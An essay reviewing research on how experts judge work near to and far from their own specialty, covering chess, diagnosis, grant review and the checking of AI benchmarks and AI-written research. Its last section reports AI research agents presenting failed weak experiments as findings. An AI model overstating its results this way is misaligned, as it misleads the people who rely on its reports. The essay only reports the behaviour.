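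Specialists may favor diagnoses from their own field partly because they assume diseases are as common elsewhere as in their own clinic. Suppose 60% of the breathless patients in a cardiologist's clinic have heart failure, but only 20% of those on a general ward. A finding that is twice as common in heart failure as in other causes of breathlessness raises the probability to 75% in the clinic and 33% on the ward. A cardiologist who uses the clinic's rate on the ward will be far too confident that a patient has heart failure. If this is the main cause, telling doctors how common each disease is among their current patients should help. It may not help much if they favor these diagnoses because they think of them first.

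Patel and colleagues found that doctors' specialties influenced which parts of a case they chose to explain. They asked six cardiologists, six psychiatrists and six surgeons to explain the illness of an unemployed 27-year-old man. He had a high fever, a heart murmur, a brief loss of vision in one eye and puncture wounds on his arm, and he mentioned that a cat had bitten him. The diagnosis was acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart, probably contracted by injecting drugs. The table shows how many doctors in each group explained each part of the diagnosis.

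| Part of the illness | Cardiologists | Psychiatrists | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug injection | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Infection | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Sudden onset | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Leaking heart valve | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Clots carried to other organs | 5 | 2 | 3 |

All six cardiologists explained the valve, but only four of the 12 other doctors did. If specialty made no difference, there would be about a 1% chance that all six cardiologists were among the ten doctors who explained it. One psychiatrist attributed nearly everything, including the fever, to drugs and stress, and ignored the heart.

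The results fit the prediction for psychiatrists less well. Patel and colleagues expected psychiatrists to concentrate on the social side of the case, and they write that more psychiatrists than surgeons explained the drug use, but their table lists five psychiatrists and six surgeons. The surgeons also gave the most explanations overall, 22 of a possible 30, compared with 18 for the cardiologists and 16 for the psychiatrists. Only one of the six cardiologists explained the sudden onset, although an infected heart valve would normally count as within their field. Patel and colleagues say the sudden onset can change the treatment and may determine whether the patient lives. A case whose final diagnosis belongs to one specialty can evidently contain important parts that another specialty handles better.

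Rikers, Winkel and colleagues (2003), in *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts*, found that doctors working outside their field differed from those within it mainly in speed and accuracy, and not, as the researchers had expected, in which parts of a case they concentrated on. Whether doctors are drawn to the details they know from their own specialty may therefore depend on the case. The endocarditis patient offered something familiar to each specialty, while a case that belongs more purely to one field may offer an outsider nothing familiar to focus on.

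Familiar patterns can also mislead experts inside their own area. *Inflexibility of experts* describes experiments in which chess players faced problems with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and reduced their problem-solving to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. This loss isn't directly comparable to the one standard deviation that players lost outside their own openings, because the researchers chose these problems for their tempting but inferior solution. The strongest players were the least prone to the effect.

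The medical experiments support the claim that specialists are too ready to explain an ambiguous case with causes they know well. This is not a general preference for anything familiar, since grant reviewers tend to score proposals close to their own work more harshly.

### Patients with vague complaints

Some patients have symptoms, such as weakness or dizziness, that don't point to any specialty. In *Correlates of Diagnostic Accuracy in Patients with Nonspecific Complaints*, Hertwig, Meier and colleagues (2013) gave 112 physicians the histories of six real patients with such symptoms from a Swiss emergency department. Two experienced internists had determined each diagnosis from hospital reports and 30 days of follow-up. The physicians listed the three diagnoses they thought most likely for each patient.

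| Group | Right diagnosis ranked first (of 6) | Right diagnosis among the three (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 emergency physicians | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 50 hospital internists | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 26 family practitioners | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Emergency physicians and internists did equally well. Specialty predicted accuracy only between hospital doctors and family practitioners, who differed by 0.8 diagnoses, which is 13 percentage points, or three-quarters of a standard deviation among the physicians. This gap almost disappeared on a seventh history, an obvious heart attack, which 111 of the 112 physicians diagnosed correctly.

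The gap may have little to do with the breadth of the doctors' training. Hertwig and colleagues point out that emergency doctors both recorded the cases and judged the answers, which may have favoured hospital doctors. Family practitioners might have done better with vague complaints from their own practices. They were also about 18 years older on average than the hospital doctors, and across the whole sample, older and more experienced physicians did worse. Age and specialty overlap too much for the comparison to separate their effects.

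Where doctors worked seems to matter, but more years of practice didn't help. This makes sense if accuracy depends on seeing many similar cases and finding out what each patient had. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that vague complaints have so many possible causes that even an experienced doctor sees too few patients with each cause to learn from them. Specialists may have the same problem with cases outside their field.

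The results also show why physicians need to be able to dismiss findings. Two experts had marked one or two findings in each history as the real clues. Physicians who named only those as crucial were right 93% of the time, compared with 65% for those who named all of them plus other findings. For one patient with long-standing frailty, 59 physicians focused on her rapid decline over the previous two weeks, and only 4 of them put the right diagnosis first. This lends some support to Joseph and Patel's view that noticing the right facts isn't enough, although the study didn't select these physicians for being inside or outside a subspecialty.

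### What carries over between fields

Specialists still have plenty of useful knowledge when they move into another field. Chassy and Gobet separate single-use knowledge, which fits one exact situation, from knowledge with many uses. Memorised opening moves are single-use. Chassy and Gobet estimate from 76,562 games that masters know about 100,000 of these moves, which don't help once an opponent plays a different opening. Principles of strategy and common tactics still apply, which is presumably why a grandmaster outside her usual openings would still play like a master.

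Scientists also have both kinds of knowledge. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, studied how psychologists design and interpret experiments. They compared psychologists working on a problem from their own research area, such as cognitive psychologists planning a memory experiment, with psychologists from a different area and with undergraduates. Both groups of psychologists had general research skill, but only the first had specialist knowledge of the topic, so comparing them helps separate the effects of the two.

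The psychologists used many skills that didn't depend on the topic, and bright, motivated undergraduates lacked many of them. *General and Specific Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, a conference paper on the same research, adds that some of these skills aren't confined to scientists.

A psychologist reviewing a study from another area can therefore probably still notice that it has no control group, or that two things changed at once and either could explain the result. The same reviewer may not know that a standard questionnaire works badly with children, or that three earlier teams failed to get the same effect. Outside their area, reviewers would then mostly miss more of the flaws that require knowledge of the topic, but could catch general design flaws about as often as before. Averaging their accuracy over both kinds of flaw would hide that difference.

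But all the researchers Schunn and Anderson studied were psychologists, and different areas of psychology share many methods. A psychologist reviewing a chemistry protocol would be able to apply much less of what they know.

### From solving a problem to checking an answer

Participants in these experiments produced their own answers, so none of the experiments measured how often experts catch errors in someone else's. Starting from a proposed answer could make the work easier, because the checker might never have thought of it. It could also hide the loss of accuracy outside a specialty, if checkers accept a plausible answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. Joseph and Patel's view suggests the second outcome, since checking consists mostly of judging hypotheses. But their evidence comes from nine doctors and one patient, and Elstein and colleagues dispute much of it.

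Written cases also leave out much of professional work. Somebody has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and put them in order. A real checker must also notice when an important fact is missing, which is presumably harder in an unfamiliar field. But a neurologist with an unfamiliar heart patient can normally order another test, look up a guideline or call a cardiologist, and the three-minute exercise allowed none of these. The experiments could therefore underestimate the loss of accuracy for a checker who works alone with incomplete information, and overestimate it for one who has time and helpful colleagues.

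Chess gives the best evidence that leaving one's area causes the loss, but it is a poor guide to the size of the loss in other professions. The gap may be larger in chess than in medicine because playing an opening depends unusually heavily on memorised knowledge that applies only to that opening. But it could also be smaller, because a player's familiar and unfamiliar openings share the same pieces and rules, while a neuroradiologist who moves from brains to knees meets different anatomy and diseases. The standard deviations also differ in meaning, since the one on the Elo scale describes the spread among all rated players, most of them far below master level, while Hertwig's describes the spread among practising physicians.

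The chess experiment also compared only positions inside and outside each player's specialty, so it can't show whether the loss is smaller in closely related openings than in distant ones.

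## Grant review by scientists near to and far from the topic

Grant reviewers judge work that somebody else has written, so their task is closer to checking AI work than the tasks in the chess and medical experiments were. Researchers can also measure how far each reviewer's own work is from a proposal's topic, instead of sorting cases into in-field and out-of-field. But a proposal describes research that mostly hasn't happened yet, so researchers rarely have a reference standard for judging which reviewer was right.

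### A competition with randomly assigned reviewers

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on hormone-related diseases and received 150 proposals, each about six pages long and written by one scientist. The best 12 won $2,500 each and a better chance at a share of $1 million in later grants.

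The reviewers were 142 of the school's researchers, with an average of 101 publications each. Roughly a third had published on hormone-related disease, another third had not but had a co-author who had, and the rest had no connection to the subject. The experimenters randomly assigned 15 proposals to each reviewer, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs and gave each proposal about 14 reviewers. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's names, and reviewers worked alone. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on disease care, patients or research.

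To measure intellectual distance, Boudreau and colleagues used the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. A librarian gave each proposal about 12 of these keywords. Let *p* be 1 if the proposal has a given keyword and 0 if it doesn't, and let *e* be the number of the reviewer's papers with that keyword. The overlap between proposal and reviewer, summed over all keywords, is then:

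overlap = Σ*pe* ÷ (√Σ*p*² × √Σ*e*²)

Suppose a proposal has four keywords, including diabetes and insulin. A reviewer with three papers on diabetes, four on insulin and none on anything else has an overlap of 7 ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.70. A second reviewer has the same seven papers plus 12 on kidney transplants, which lowers the overlap to 7 ÷ (2 × 13) = 0.27. The second reviewer has published just as much on the topic but counts as more distant. The measure therefore reflects how concentrated a reviewer's work is on the topic, which isn't quite the same as how much they know about it. Boudreau and colleagues ranked all reviewer-proposal pairs by overlap, from the 1st percentile (closest) to the 100th (most distant).

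Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The average score was 1.10 points higher for the most distant pairs of reviewer and proposal than for the closest. Part of that difference could come from some reviewers being stricter than others, for example if hormone specialists gave lower scores to all proposals. Boudreau and colleagues therefore compared each reviewer's scores for closer and more distant proposals, and used the other reviewers' scores to adjust for proposal quality. The estimated difference was then 0.86 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.5.

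This is a same-person comparison, which is scarce in radiology. Boudreau and colleagues call the effect large, and it is about half the standard deviation of 1.7 points that remained after they adjusted for each proposal's average score and each reviewer's general strictness. But the effect is the difference between the two extremes of distance, and a reviewer at the 75th percentile would score a proposal only about 0.4 points higher than one at the 25th.

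Scores rose steadily with distance. Boudreau and colleagues caution that all their reviewers were medical researchers, so the distances probably resemble those between subfields of one science more than the distance between fields such as medicine and engineering. That makes the result more relevant to subspecialties, although it concerns leniency rather than accuracy.

They also calculated how much the ranking, which was built from 14 people's scores, would have changed if only the closest reviewer had scored each proposal. On average, a proposal would have moved 31.8 places out of 150. This is not strong evidence that expertise matters, because chance differences between reviewers would produce a change of about that size whether or not the lone reviewer was an expert. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, so one reviewer's score has a correlation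 of about 0.51 (√0.26) with the proposal's average. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a single reviewer picked at random would then move proposals by about 34 places on average, compared with 50 if the proposals were shuffled completely.

A second test gives somewhat better evidence that close experts judge differently. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted the experts' scores for each reviewer's general strictness and for remaining differences in distance from the topic. The adjustment moved the experts' ranking further from the group's, but only among the high-scoring proposals. If the rankings had differed only because of these factors, the adjustment should have brought them closer together. Boudreau and colleagues infer that close experts see subtle differences between good proposals that other reviewers miss.

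### Why closer reviewers might be harsher

Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations for the lower scores from reviewers close to the topic, and two of them don't fit the results. One is that distant reviewers know less, so their scores contain more noise. Noise alone would spread their scores more widely without changing the average, but the average changed and the spread didn't increase. The other is that reviewers mark a proposal down when they feel unsure about it, but then the distant reviewers would have given the lower scores.

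Private interest could lead a reviewer to praise close work because it brings attention and money to the field, or to mark it down because the applicant is a rival. Boudreau and colleagues expected rivalry to show up as an especially strong reaction to the closest proposals, above all when these were also novel, but they found neither pattern. The effect of closeness also didn't vary noticeably with the reviewer's seniority or sex, and it had the same direction for almost all reviewers.

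They favour a third explanation, in which experts closer to the topic notice more, and most of the extra things they notice are flaws. A proposal's promise is usually clear from its first page, but only someone who knows the methods will spot a doubtful assay or an unrealistic recruitment target. This explanation agrees with the research on pattern recognition in chess and medicine.

The case against private interest is weaker than it looks. The test of whether reviewers react differently to work that is both close to their own and novel used only 689 pairs, and its result (−0.38, with a standard error of 1.06) is compatible with an effect larger than that of distance. Rivalry that grows with closeness would also produce a straight line. Boudreau and colleagues reached the third explanation mostly by elimination, since they had scores but no count of the flaws each reviewer noticed.

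Even if closer reviewers do raise more objections, the extra objections may be wrong. Suppose a proposal has five real flaws and each objection lowers its score by one point. A distant reviewer finds two of the flaws. A close reviewer who finds three will score the proposal one point lower. So will a close reviewer who finds the same two and adds a mistaken objection, but this reviewer has the same detection rate as the distant one and an extra false alarm.

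### Self-rated experts

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found a difference in the same direction in ordinary grant review. They used 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications from 2009 to 2012, written by 1,044 reviewers for the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organises reviews for funders. Two reviewers assessed each application without talking to each other, and both knew who the applicant was. They rated the application's merit and their own expertise on the topic from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning the highest merit or the most expertise.

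Reviewers gave scores about 0.28 points better for each point lower they rated their own expertise. This adds up to 0.84 points across the whole range of expertise in the data.

That larger figure depends on very few people. About 90% of reviewers rated their expertise at 2.0 or better, meaning the application was at least in their general area of active research. Only about 3% of the reviews came from people who put themselves outside that area. Gallo and colleagues therefore mostly compared specialists who were nearer to or further from the topic within a field, so their straight-line fit provides little evidence about outsiders.

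Self-rating is also a problem because people who think highly of their own knowledge may be harsher critics, which would produce the same correlation even if expertise had no effect. Most reviewers assessed only one or two applications, so Gallo and colleagues couldn't compare each person's scores on familiar and unfamiliar topics the way Boudreau and colleagues did. The institute had also chosen reviewers for their relevant expertise, who could decline an invitation after seeing the abstract.

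Senior reviewers' scores depended less on their expertise here than junior reviewers' scores did, whereas seniority made no difference in Boudreau's experiment. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may give weight to an applicant's track record, which they could do only because they knew who the applicant was.

### Robot arms for NASA

An engineering experiment gives a better view of what reviewers notice, because the evaluators had to explain their ratings. NASA, the American space agency, had collected designs for a robotic arm for Astrobee, a small robot that floats around inside the International Space Station. The problem draws on two fields, robotics and aerospace. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), published in the *Strategic Management Journal*, reports how 354 evaluators assessed 101 of these designs and analyses 3,007 of their comments. (A 2023 working paper on the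 experiment, *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?* by Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues, counted 374 evaluators.)

The researchers recruited evaluators through Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for contract work, and assigned the designs to them at random. The published paper compares three kinds of expertise:

| Evaluators | Novelty ratings | Feasibility ratings |
|---|---|---|
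| Domain-specific (experts in one of the problem's fields) | baseline | baseline |
| Domain-spanning (experts across the problem's fields) | higher | similar |
| Domain-adjacent (experts in a neighbouring field) | higher | higher |

Evaluators from neighbouring fields were more generous than the specialists on both counts, as Boudreau's results suggest. In the working paper, evaluators with relevant expertise were also harsher about feasibility than those with none. Experts in a single field commented more on the details of components and found more weaknesses in them, while those who knew both fields wrote more about how the components worked together. This supports the idea that closer experts notice more problems, without relying on ruling out other explanations.

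Distance alone can't explain the ratings, though. The domain-spanning evaluators, who knew the most about the problem as a whole, were about as strict as the specialists on feasibility and more generous on novelty. If being closer to the problem always made people harsher, they would have given the lowest ratings. Perhaps an evaluator who knows aerospace as well as robotics can see what an unusual joint would make possible, where someone who knows only robotics would see the risk.

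*Beyond feasibility filters* recommends using specialists to screen for feasibility and domain-spanning experts to spot promising combinations. It describes evaluators from adjacent fields as more open but less rigorous. The experiment found that they gave more generous ratings, but "less rigorous" is an interpretation. The specialists may have been too strict, since the experiment compared evaluators' ratings with one another and not with the performance of finished arms.

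### NIH panels and later citations

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) compared reviewers' decisions at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, with later outcomes. NIH panels of scientists meet to discuss applications and vote on them. Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, covers almost 100,000 applications.

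Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so applicants with many related reviewers would probably do better anyway. Each panel has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. To account for applicants' quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. These applicants should be about equally good, so a difference in their success should come from having more reviewers with influence who know their field.

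Li measured each application's quality by citations to the applicant's later papers on the same topic. Applicants for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the work they propose, so they tend to publish it even if the panel turns them down. She matched applications to papers by comparing their titles and abstracts, and kept only papers that appeared too soon for the grant money to have affected them. She could therefore measure the quality of rejected applications too, which Gallo and colleagues describe as very difficult.

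Researchers can distinguish favouritism from knowledge if they have a measure of application quality. For example, a panel of unrelated reviewers might fund 30% of strong applications and 10% of weak ones. If related reviewers differed only in favouring their own field, they would fund more of both, perhaps 35% and 15%. If they differed only in knowing more, they would fund more of the strong applications and fewer of the weak ones, perhaps 40% and 5%.

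Li found both effects. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in the application's quality. She quotes one NIH reviewer: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". But panels were also better at identifying good work when a permanent member knew the area. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?*, adapted from Li's paper, shows funding rising more steeply with later citations when closely related reviewers were involved.

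The size of this advantage varies between versions of the paper. In the 2013 draft, the correlation Li uses to measure it was over 50% higher with a related permanent member. Gallo and colleagues, citing a 2015 version, report a 30% increase in the correlation between funding decisions and quality. The net benefit is small in either case, because favouritism offsets much of the benefit of reviewers' knowledge. Li estimates in the draft that treating related applicants as if they were unrelated would lower the quality of NIH-funded research by 2% to 3%, and says only in the published abstract that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

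Citations are also an imperfect standard for judging reviewers' accuracy, because the reviewers who had cited an applicant belong to the community that will go on citing that applicant. If toxicologists overrate a certain kind of toxicology, they will both fund it and cite it, and the citations will make their funding decisions look accurate. Some of the apparent accuracy of related reviewers may therefore be agreement with their colleagues.

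### Why NIH panels favoured close work

Li found that reviewers whose work was related to the applicant's were more generous, while Boudreau found that reviewers close to the topic were harsher. The studies differ in at least three ways. Li's NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names, they discussed applications before voting, and Li measured closeness by citation instead of topic.

The reviewers in Gallo's study also knew the applicants' names, but those closest to the topic were still harsher, so knowing the name doesn't seem to be enough to reverse the effect. The citation measure is probably an important part of the explanation. Scientists mostly cite work they find useful, so a reviewer who has cited an applicant has often already formed a good opinion of them. The keyword measure would count two people who work on the same hormone as close, even if they have no respect for each other's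 methods.

Discussion could also matter, because a panel member who knows the area can argue for an application, and colleagues who know less may defer. Boudreau's and Gallo's reviewers had no colleagues to persuade. But neither study tested discussion separately, so we can only guess how much it contributes.

Boudreau and colleagues could measure whether close reviewers gave higher or lower scores overall, but not whether those scores tracked quality better. Li could measure both, and found that related reviewers were more generous and also better at telling strong applications from weak ones, so judging them by leniency alone would have made them look merely biased. The two results on leniency therefore don't contradict each other on accuracy.

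### When experts disagree more

If expertise makes reviewers more accurate, one might expect experts to agree with each other. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) registered this prediction for *Why do reviewers disagree?* before analysing the data. They collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and, after exclusions, analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications. They measured disagreement as the distance between each score, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average score that reviewers of the same type gave the application.

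The average deviation was 0.57 points. Among external experts, whom funders choose for their knowledge of an application's subject, it was 0.088 points (about 15%) higher. The prediction failed, but the difference is tiny on a seven-point scale.

The 15% figure leaves out the effect of in-depth reviews, which external experts also do. Hesselberg and colleagues entered that effect separately in their model, and it lowered disagreement by 0.032 points. With it included, an external expert deviated by only 0.056 points more than an ordinary panel member, or about 10%. Funders may also send external experts their most complicated applications, which any reviewers would disagree about more. All four funders try to match applications to reviewers' competence, so the panel members weren't complete outsiders.

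Gallo and colleagues found a similar pattern among applications with weaker scores. Two reviewers who rated their own expertise as high differed by 1.09 points on average, while two who rated it lower differed by 0.95. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that experts are more aware of problems on which informed people can reasonably disagree.

Greater disagreement can even accompany greater accuracy. Imagine a serious flaw in a proposal that a close reviewer notices 60% of the time and a distant reviewer 10% of the time. Two reviewers agree if both notice it or both miss it:

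| | Chance of noticing the flaw | Two reviewers agree | At least one of three notices it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close reviewers | 60% | 52% | 94% |
| Distant reviewers | 10% | 82% | 27% |

The distant reviewers agree much more often, almost always because both have missed the flaw. If a funder chose reviewers for their agreement, it would choose the wrong ones. The close reviewers' advantage is also largest if one person's objection is enough to make the others look again. Averaging the scores would dilute it. (The last column assumes that reviewers notice the flaw independently. People trained in the same field probably share some blind spots, so three close reviewers would do a little worse than 94%.)

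Agreement still limits accuracy, because reviewers who disagree can't all be right. In the Norwegian data, differences between applications accounted for only 18% to 29% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the funder. The correlation between one reviewer's score and an application's true quality can't be higher than the square root of that share, so it is at most 0.42 to 0.54. It could be far lower if reviewers share mistakes. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that funders, which typically use three to five reviewers per application, would need between 8 and about 14 to reach the usual threshold for good reliability.

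Consistent differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing individual reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Differences between applications explained 24.1%, and 55.2% was unexplained.

### Planting known flaws

Of these studies, only Li's compares reviewers' judgments with anything outside the review, but her measure takes years to collect and favours fashionable work. An experimenter could instead test whether distant reviewers miss more flaws by writing flaws into proposals and counting how many each reviewer finds.

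Such an experiment should count general design flaws separately from flaws that take knowledge of the topic to spot, such as an antibody that binds the wrong protein, because a reviewer's distance from the topic probably matters mainly for the second kind. It would also need some proposals without flaws, to measure false alarms, and reviewers and proposals from at least two fields, to allow for differences in difficulty.

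A funder shouldn't plant flaws in applicants' proposals in a real competition, but it could add invented proposals that contain them. The sample size needed is feasible. If each proposal in Boudreau's experiment had contained one planted flaw, closer and more distant reviewers would each have provided about 1,065 of the 2,130 readings. Assuming the readings are independent, that is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of flaws caught from 40% among closer reviewers to 34% among more distant ones.

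## Experts checking AI test questions and AI research

Test questions for AI systems come with official answers, so later checkers can count the wrong answers that the original reviewers let through. But few projects that check test questions or AI research were designed to compare in-field with out-of-field checkers, because their organisers wanted a reliable test or a verdict on one piece of research. The results show how often expert-reviewed material contains errors and what the closest experts think of some AI work. They seldom show whether a checker's distance from the topic made a difference.

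### Biologists answering questions from their own areas

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot virology experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of an AI model called Beam, lists 279 questions in the full test. Of these, 172 include images, so Beam was tested on only the other 107.

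The report also covers a similar test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested expert biologists on questions tailored to each one's area of expertise. Their median score was below 31%.

That is a very low score for in-field experts, and it has at least two possible explanations. First, "their own area" may still be much broader than what a biologist knows well. Suppose an expert gets 80% of questions right on the one or two pathogens they handle every week, and 20% on the rest of their area. If one question in six concerns the familiar pathogens, the overall score is 30%. Second, the questions may be hard for everyone, so that the expert would get about 30% on any part of the area. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by checking whether each expert's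 correct answers cluster around the pathogens they work with.

Some of the official answers could also be wrong, in which case an expert who knew better would lose marks.

The median covers only in-field experts, so it can't show how much accuracy falls outside an expert's field. As a rough guide, under the chess-rating formula, a 200-point loss like the one in unfamiliar openings would lower a score of 31% to about 12%. A study with about 75 independent answers from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large.

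The out-of-field group would have to be biologists from neighbouring areas, because a comparison with lay people would also measure the effect of general training in biology. Suppose lay evaluators pick the better of two AI answers 55% of the time, biologists from a neighbouring subfield 80%, and in-field biologists 85%. A study that compared only lay people with in-field biologists would find a 30-point gap, of which 25 points come from having any training in biology and only 5 from being in the right subfield. Studies of how people judge AI answers need all three levels of expertise, as in Schunn and Anderson's research on psychologists, which had undergraduates as the lowest level. Otherwise, a large gap between experts and the public could be mistaken for evidence that every subfield needs its own checker.

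### Five minutes per question

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tested each question on several leading AI models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers.

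The questions were meant to defeat every available AI model. The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own domain. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its contributor improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. The reviewer guide suggested spending three to five minutes on a question, and reviewers didn't have to check an answer if doing so would take more than five.

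A "domain" can also be very wide. One of the published sample questions asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A plant geneticist and a bird anatomist both have biology degrees, but only the anatomist has much chance of knowing the answer. The geneticist could probably find it with an afternoon in the library, so distance from the topic may matter more when reviewers have only a few minutes.

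The method of selecting questions raises the share with wrong answers, however close the reviewers' expertise is to the subject. If a contributor submits a wrong answer, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, and the question goes on to review. Suppose 4% of the 70,000 attempts (2,800) had wrong official answers, and the models were marked as failing all of them. Suppose the models also failed 10,200 of the other 67,200. Reviewers would then receive 13,000 questions, of which 2,800 (22%) had wrong official answers, even though only 4% of the original attempts did.

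*HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a later effort to recheck and repair the questions, including those in chemistry and biomedicine. Its checkers kept a question only if experts judged both the problem and the final answer to be clear, correct and stable. The original selection had counted failure by several strong models in a question's favour, but the checkers treated it as a possible sign of a hidden assumption or a wrong answer and could send the question back to experts because of it.

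Most of these checkers were researchers with master's degrees or doctorates, trained in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine or computer science. These disciplines are broad, so an organic chemist might still have checked a question on the chemistry of metals. Closer attention and a stricter rule could expose many errors even if the new checkers' specialties were no closer to the question topics than those of the old checkers.

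The original reviewers' distance from the question's topic is a plausible but unproven cause of wrong answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The five-minute limit and the selection of questions that models got wrong could each have caused many of them. A better test would be to record every reviewer's research topics, measure their overlap with the question as Boudreau and colleagues did for grant proposals, and see whether distant reviewers approved more wrong answers in the same amount of time.

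### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which are harder to check than most test questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days.

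In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid but had people check them before changing anything. It released the corrected version on 12 June and said this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

systems-analysis.ru breaks down the changes. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is at research level.

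| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Tier 4 has a slightly lower error rate than the easier tiers. If errors came mainly from a shortage of people close enough to the topic, Tier 4's rate should probably be higher, because fewer mathematicians can follow research-level problems. But Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so its true error rate could be anywhere from about 10 points higher than the easier tiers' rate to about 19 points lower. The comparison therefore provides little evidence either way about whether experts' distance from the topic affects error rates.

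Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of the 128 in the easier tiers, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

We can't calculate the reviewers' error rate from the 42% alone, because it also depends on how many faulty problems they caught. If they rejected or repaired another 147, they found half of the errors, but if they caught only 16, they found about a tenth. Even knowing the rate wouldn't tell us whether the mathematicians who missed an error worked in another branch or didn't have several hours to spare, so distance from their specialty is only a suspected cause, as with *Humanity's Last Exam*.

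### The original authors as judges

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks on their own. The agents couldn't look up the papers' findings. The people who had written the papers graded the answers, and they were the closest judges available because they had spent months on the same questions.

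Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments.

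The original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and engineering, and said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

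Nobody further from the topic graded the same papers, so the study can't show that the original authors saw anything a researcher in a neighbouring subspecialty would have missed. Their criticisms suggest that only some of the flaws took knowledge of the topic to notice. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal could work. Any trained scientist could notice that. He also objected that the paper's positive contribution repeated one earlier study and achieved only a fraction of what another had, which a reviewer would need to know the topic to notice.

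AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. One of its criticisms was that the persona paper relied on hand-picked traits. But it listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The original authors made clearer which problems were fatal. This resembles Joseph and Patel's disputed claim that specialist knowledge helps more in judging hypotheses than in thinking of them. The AI reviewers' accuracy is uncertain, because a program that rejected everything would have done just as well on two bad papers.

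The original authors may have graded the AI papers too harshly. They knew an AI had written the papers, they had already chosen their own approach to the question, and reviewers close to a topic tend to give lower scores. This seems unlikely to have changed the verdicts, since both scores were at the bottom of the scale and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. The graders also co-authored the study, though Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could judge them.

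Kirgis and colleagues describe three manuscripts that an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 produced for a conference workshop in 2025. Ordinary reviewers scored one of them above the acceptance threshold. This is weak evidence that ordinary reviewers accept papers the closest experts would reject, because the systems, papers and standards all differed, and chance could explain a single success. If each of three weak papers had a 20% chance of acceptance, there would be a 49% chance that at least one was accepted (1 − 0.8³).

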